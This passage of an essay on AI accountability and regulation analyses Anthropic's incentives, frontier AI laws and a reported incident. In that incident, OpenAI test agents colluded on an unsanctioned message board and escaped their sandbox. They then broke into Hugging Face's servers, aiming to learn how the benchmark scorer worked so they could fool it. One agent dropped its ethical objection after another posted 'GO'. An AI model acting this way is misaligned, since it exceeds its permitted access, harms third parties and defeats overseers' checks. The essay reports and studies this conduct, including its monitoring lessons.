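However, Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The company therefore describes automated research as a danger in its safety policy and as a goal to its investors. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can hardly pay for without selling ever better models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between its reactor programme and its safety reviews, although its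 commissioners did not own shares in the reactors.

The stock-market listing adds to the pressure. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. A risk report that led Anthropic to withhold its best model could now cost a great many shareholders money. So far they do not seem to have punished caution. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) put the shares about 45 per cent above the offer price on 4 December, only days after Amodei announced the delay. But a six-week delay is only a small test of their patience.

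Anthropic's control of the evidence is a more basic problem than its conflict of interest, because it limits what anyone else can do about that conflict. METR was better off than the FAA had been with Boeing, since it knew which facts the public could not see and was free to say that they existed. But unlike the FAA, which could refuse to approve an aircraft, METR can only publish its opinion and hope that Anthropic, Anthropic's customers or a government will act on it.

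The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. Legislators could then examine the redacted evidence without giving it to the company's competitors, as long as they kept it secret and had staff who could understand it.

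## The Hugging Face break-in: who answered for OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Anthropic's risk reports cover harm its models might do, but in this case the harm had already happened and somebody had to answer for it.

This backward-looking responsibility can mean explaining the harm, repairing it, taking the blame or being legally liable, and each may fall to different people.

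### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution.

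*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations study AI safety. The three researchers found that about 1,200 agents had made contact on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

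In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after studying the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents could produce the code for any problem. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to fail them for getting the code in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack gained them nothing.

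Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and a few refused to take part. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, as though that agent had the authority to permit it.

### Who explained it

KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says that one of its security alerts led it to the agents on 19 July, and that it linked them to the Hugging Face attack a day later. California's lawyers say OpenAI has claimed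 that it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of the agents. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew about the attack several days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI followed with a 37-page report on 26 August. Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical and noted that it left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge whether anyone had told the agents where to stop.

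Wijk and colleagues published their 91-page report the same day. OpenAI had invited them in, let them work at its offices for six days and given them about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

The larger restriction was on what the independent investigators could examine. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the break-in went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were any good. It also excluded the earlier warning signs and a later attack in which the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research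 infrastructure. This left OpenAI to explain its own actions.

METR had wanted something broader. In July, The Decoder reported that it was urging AI companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. The researchers would need the companies' permission, whereas the accident investigators in the Alaska Airlines case did not need Boeing's.

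### Who repaired it

Hugging Face had to make the first repairs, which meant containing the attack and working out what the agents had accessed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data is compatible with this finding, because it referred to OpenAI's customers.

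OpenAI then helped with the investigation, gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence, and told other software companies about flaws that the agents had found in their products. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for collaborating but added that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Hugging Face can forgive OpenAI for the losses it suffered itself, but not on behalf of everyone else whose computers the agents might have attacked.

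OpenAI also shut down the research model behind most of the attack, paused some training, and in August was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. When the software raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

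### Was anybody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that nobody might be responsible. *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the idea that we usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know what it will do and can control it. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour in response to experience, so in time neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. It is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee or control, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm such machines cause, and that a society must either give them up or accept this gap.

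OpenAI's agents look like a good example. Nobody programmed them to set up a message board. OpenAI believes that the habit grew out of training models to cooperate on shared tasks, and that the models then began to communicate where it had not intended them to. The staff who designed that training were not trying to produce agents that would hack together.

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack depends on how specifically one describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that 700 agents would break into Hugging Face to fool a check that did not exist. It was much easier to predict that a model might hack something it shouldn't if OpenAI told it to hack, reduced its safeguards and gave it a problem it might be unable to solve. Researchers have known for at least a decade that models find unintended ways to earn a reward. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable,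 not the exact sequence of events.

OpenAI also had more specific warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. The security team rebuilt the system and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. This is the problem of many hands inside one company. As at Boeing, employees collectively had information that the people making the decision lacked.

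In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the isolated environment before using it, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. This is a good reason to blame OpenAI less for the escape, but a weaker excuse for failing to notice it for so long.

OpenAI also chose the model, the problems, the safeguards and how much computing power each agent could use. It later found that agents with an exceptionally large allowance for reasoning had driven the incident. When it repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

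OpenAI could also have stopped the test at any time, but didn't know it needed to. It already had software for monitoring its models' reasoning, but hadn't used it on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack. Even so, ignorance is a weak excuse for OpenAI, because it came from not using a monitor the company already had.

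Matthias's argument therefore does little to excuse OpenAI as a company. It is more convincing for individual employees, since an engineer who started the test in July may never have heard about the messages in May. It would also be more convincing for a developer that had monitored its agents, acted on every warning and still failed to stop them. Even then, the developer could be legally liable without being to blame, just as someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was.

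OpenAI accepted some blame, though its wording varied. In the passage of its technical report that Forlini quotes, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and only this wording admits a fault. OpenAI also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot", which will make it harder for OpenAI or any other developer to describe the next such attack as unforeseeable.

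### California's lawsuit

State governments were not satisfied with OpenAI's explanations. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states seeking transparency and accountability. California began its own investigation, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". This wording treats the agents' actions as OpenAI's own, which leaves no room for a responsibility gap.

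California claims that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair business practices, partly by misleading people about how closely it controlled its tests. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. The state could win on the first claim even if nobody could have predicted the attack, provided it shows that OpenAI promised safeguards it did not have.

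California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while it had told the public about only 27 incidents. The count does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and the state says that OpenAI refused to give it the details. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI has said that it engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

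The fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. The court might instead count, for example, the number of customers OpenAI misled, which would make the total much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to the company's practices. Such an order would matter more than the fines, because OpenAI could not drop it later as it could drop a voluntary safeguard.

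*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The objection to being singled out may be fair, since METR has recorded dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. But it does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, because if every major lab knew about the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

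The case has only just begun. No court has ruled on the allegations, and nobody has yet borne legal liability for the attack. In late November Bonta was still making his case to the public, writing in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as reported in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Whatever happens to the bills in Congress on developer liability, the suit could also produce a better explanation of the attack, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that METR could only ask for.

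### A test that was meant to protect people

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models were and what safeguards they would need before release. The harm therefore came from an assessment that was supposed to protect people. Critics of Fouchier and Kawaoka's flu research had also feared harm from work meant to protect people.

OpenAI had a good reason to reduce the safeguards, since testing a model that refuses to hack shows little about what it could do for someone who found a way around the refusal. An outside assessor would need to reduce them too, and could cause the same harm if it did not isolate its computers well. Giving these tests to an independent body would therefore remove OpenAI's conflict of interest but not the danger to companies like Hugging Face.

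Monitoring an agent does not make it worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have measured the models' full abilities and still had somebody ready to stop them. A dangerous test also needs approval from someone who knows what went wrong last time, just as a laboratory needs a permit to work with a dangerous virus. If such a person had been in charge in early July, they might have asked what the agents had been doing before the outage. OpenAI says it now has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

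## Frontier AI laws: duties of developers, assessors and governments

OpenAI wrote its new rules on who can stop a dangerous test, and it can change them. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to turn such voluntary safety policies into legal duties. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging that frontier developers should write, publish and follow a *safety framework*, a document explaining how they will assess and limit the risks of their models. The developer therefore makes the first assessment almost everywhere. The laws differ much more on who checks that assessment and whether anyone can stop a release.

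### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must document how they trained and tested a model, and give information to companies that build products with it. If a model poses a *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

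A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. They decide in advance how much risk they would accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

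A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and show the AI Office by other means that it complies. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office it can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

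These are strong powers, but a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The Act is also aimed at models that companies put on the European market, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research can fall outside it. This exemption matters more than it did when the most capable models were on sale, because developers now keep their strongest models in-house and use them to build the next ones.

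### California and New York

California's legislators first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Several states then turned to bills that focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

One of them became SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which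 European law largely does not regulate.

The law makes a company's own promises enforceable, since the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. But the company writes the framework, and nobody routinely checks whether it is adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers, which may lead to more tips, but it gives no official the power to stop a release.

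New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The legislature originally voted to forbid developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped the ban in negotiations with the governor.

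According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so a developer in OpenAI's position might have to report it only if the agents' behaviour counted as deception of that kind. This definition seems too narrow, because harmless malfunctions can still be useful warnings, as several could have been before Three Mile Island.

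### Three bills in Congress

The federal government already reviews some new models before release, under an executive order that makes the process voluntary. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) announced a letter in which five Democratic senators called this oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque. Without knowing what counts as passing, developers cannot easily prepare for a review, and the public cannot tell how strict it was.

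By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to replace this arrangement, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

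The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety so far, but thought that overriding state laws made it worse than no law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its duties varied with the size of the developer and included independent audits. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, it would still have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

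Trahan has since revised the bill and dropped this restriction on the states, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need an official's approval before releasing an advanced model. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay models, whereas under the European rules a model goes on sale unless an official finds a reason to intervene.

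The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

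*Embedded evaluators* would have a stronger position than the assessors in earlier cases. METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed to show it, and Boeing paid its authorised representatives. A government evaluator would have a legal right to work inside the company and would be employed by the government. The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. Evaluators who spend years at one company may come to share its views, but the government can reduce that risk by moving them between companies.

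The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

Finally, SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In its suit over the Hugging Face break-in, California argues that OpenAI misled people and created a public nuisance. Under a rule like SAFE's, Hugging Face could presumably claim its losses from OpenAI without showing that OpenAI did either.

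Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. A new regulator needs time to write standards and hire people. But if models keep improving at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic this autumn, they would progress about as much on well-specified tasks in those 18 months as they previously did in three years.

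| Law or bill | Who makes the first assessment | Who checks it | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | AI Office, and outside evaluators under the code | European Commission, but without advance approval |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Nobody under this law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | New state office; the attorney general can sue | Nobody under this law |
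| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developer | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Developer | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary |

### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Putting the AI regulator in the Commerce Department risks repeating the double mandate of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed reactors. The department exists largely to help American business. Phillip Bond, who said that halting nanotechnology would be unethical, was one of its under secretaries.

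If CAISI's evaluators wanted to hold back a model that would put an American company ahead of its Chinese rivals, their recommendation would go to a Secretary whose other duties include helping that company to sell abroad. The evaluators might also think about their own director, whom the Secretary would have appointed under the June draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An alternative is an independent oversight body, such as the one Senator Richard Blumenthal's office proposed in 2023, which would license the developers of sophisticated models and could audit them.

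Supporters of the Commerce Department can reply that CAISI already exists and tests models, whereas a new agency might take years to become useful. The department also has some practice at restraining industry, because it enforces export controls on advanced chips. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a reactor programme, it has no frontier model of its own to protect. President Trump also fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, so that status does not guarantee independence.

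I think this is a good argument for starting in the Commerce Department but a weaker one for staying there. In the meantime, Congress could require CAISI to publish its recommendation on each model, with the dangerous details removed, just as it made the reactor advisers' reports public in 1957. A Secretary who overruled CAISI would then at least have to explain why.

### Duties that follow the supply chain

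The frontier laws put most of the work on the developer, while other rules, such as those on banking and personal data, put most of it on the organisation that uses the AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by the legal scholar Chris Reed and five student researchers, argues that developers and the companies between them and the user should all have duties, though the user would remain primarily responsible to its regulator. Microsoft, which sells AI to many such users, funded the research.

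The paper proposes that responsibility should depend on four things, which can be put as questions:

- **Contribution:** how far did this party's choices create or increase the risk?
- **Knowledge:** what did it know about the risk, or what could it have found out?
- **Control:** could it change what the system did, or switch it off?
- **Preventive capacity:** did it have the skills, money and opportunity to prevent the harm?

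The answers often point to different parties. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not what a customer will do with it, and the customer may not know about those failures.

In an invented case, a developer trains a general-purpose model and notices in tests that it sometimes gets round restrictions that would stop it from finishing a task. A software company, the deployer, turns the model into an agent for managing overdue loans and connects it to customers' accounts. (The AI Act instead calls the user the "deployer".) A bank, the user, tells the agent to reduce missed payments. The agent starts moving money out of customers' savings without their permission.

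The developer contributed the underlying tendency and knew about it, though it could not have known about the savings accounts. It had a duty to try to remove the tendency and to warn the deployer about whatever remained. The deployer gave the agent access to the money and could have prevented the harm most easily, by letting the agent read accounts and send reminders but not make transfers. The bank chose the agent's goal and could monitor the agent and switch it off. It should have tried the agent on a few accounts first and stopped it after the first unauthorised transfer.

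The customers should get their money back from the bank, since they dealt with nobody else, and the bank can then try to recover some of it from the developer and the deployer. How much it should recover depends on the details. If the developer hid its test results, the developer bears far more of the responsibility. If the deployer supplied a setting that required an employee to approve every transfer, and the bank turned it off to save time, the bank has a weak claim.

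The bank could not escape responsibility by saying that the agent acted alone. After an automated system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority similarly argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for doing so.

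The law already gives each party some of these duties. The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its known problems, but not to work out how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, which take effect later, require the user to follow the developer's instructions, provide competent human oversight, check the data it enters, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk emerges.

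To do all this, the user needs information from companies further up the supply chain. British financial rules suggest one way to get it. When a bank hires an outside company to run its computer systems, it must make sure the supplier discloses important problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to its data and premises. Suppliers did not want to lose these customers, so they offered contracts written for financial firms, which meant the regulator had influenced them indirectly. This might work less well with AI developers, because there are so few that a small bank cannot easily switch to another.

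The four criteria are more useful for dividing blame afterwards than for deciding beforehand what each party should do. Each party in the example could argue that another had more control, as engineers already do when discussing responsibility in AI supply chains. A law based on the criteria would therefore have to turn them into specific tasks, such as warning, restricting access and monitoring, and assign each to a named party.

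They also support the frontier laws' focus on developers, at least for the most serious risks. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had trained the model, set up the test and run it, so there was no separate deployer or user to share the responsibility.

### What the rules cost, and what they expose

The expense of assessment need not fall on many companies, although companies object that safety rules are expensive and slow down useful products. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and the thresholds for computing power and revenue exempt nearly everyone else. But as developers learn to get more out of each operation, somebody may train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The laws would not cover that model unless legislators had lowered the computing threshold.

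Delay is the more serious drawback because it can keep benefits from people who need them, as Bond argued about nanotechnology. This is a reason to give reviewers firm deadlines and enough staff, and perhaps to speed up the review of models that differ little from approved ones. It is a weaker reason to have no review, since the harm from a bad release may be impossible to undo.

Developers also worry about revealing secrets, since a detailed safety report can help a competitor or someone who wants to misuse the model. Embedded evaluators partly answer this objection because they can see evidence, including the kind that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, without publishing it. The public would still have to trust them, and an evaluator who later joined a rival company would take a great deal of knowledge along. Rules on changing jobs would help, but strict ones might deter the people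 the government most needs.

### Who has the expertise?

In June, the Institute for Security and Technology commented on an earlier proposal for checks before release, writing that such checks bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An agency that cannot keep up with new models has to let some through without proper checks or delay them all.

Supporters of FRONTIER would rather use private verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that moves so fast, and that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better. Competition could attract expertise that the civil service cannot afford. But if developers choose the verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be lenient, so the government has to check them and be ready to bar bad ones, which also takes expertise. The Institute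 for Security and Technology thinks that with so few developers, government-run assessments could be both faster and more independent.

Reed and his co-authors are more pessimistic about regulators. They suspect that only the staff of the major AI providers have the expertise to analyse risks across a whole system, and suggest that the law might require those companies to do the analysis. This would use the people who know most, but the companies would again be assessing themselves. A government that cannot do the analysis itself should at least employ enough specialists to find mistakes in somebody else's.

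Developers also use their expertise in lobbying. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. He considers it much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER, and thinks it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. A legislator without expert staff would have had trouble spotting such weaknesses in a draft from a company known for its concern about safety.

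### When compliance becomes paperwork

An official can easily verify that a company ran a test, wrote a report and filed it on time, but judging whether it was the right test is much harder. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that the AI Act has this problem, because its detailed procedures improve safety only if legislators guessed correctly which ones would prevent harm. British law already requires online platforms to assess their risks. When the communications regulator, Ofcom, reviewed the first year of these assessments, it found that many companies had omitted important information and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

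Regulation can also give companies a reason not to monitor their AI closely. Monitoring produces evidence that regulators and courts may later use against them, while a company that hardly looks can say that it did not know. One finding can reveal breaches of several laws. For example, a European bank that discovers bias in its lending system may have broken financial, data protection and AI rules.

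Regulators can reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that find and report their own faults than with those that leave them for others to find. They can also examine the system while it is running, as the paper recommends, instead of reading a report months later. An embedded evaluator who can choose the test and run it unannounced is harder to satisfy with paperwork.

Liability also helps, because a developer that has to pay for its model's unintended actions regardless of what it knew gains nothing by not looking for problems. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the part that would give the other duties consequences, and the hardest to turn into a workable standard. A court would have to decide, for instance, whether an action was "unintended" when a customer gave the model a reckless instruction. Although a developer can compensate Hugging Face,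 no company could pay for a pandemic, so for harm on that scale the threat of a lawsuit afterwards is a poor substitute for someone with the power to refuse permission beforehand.
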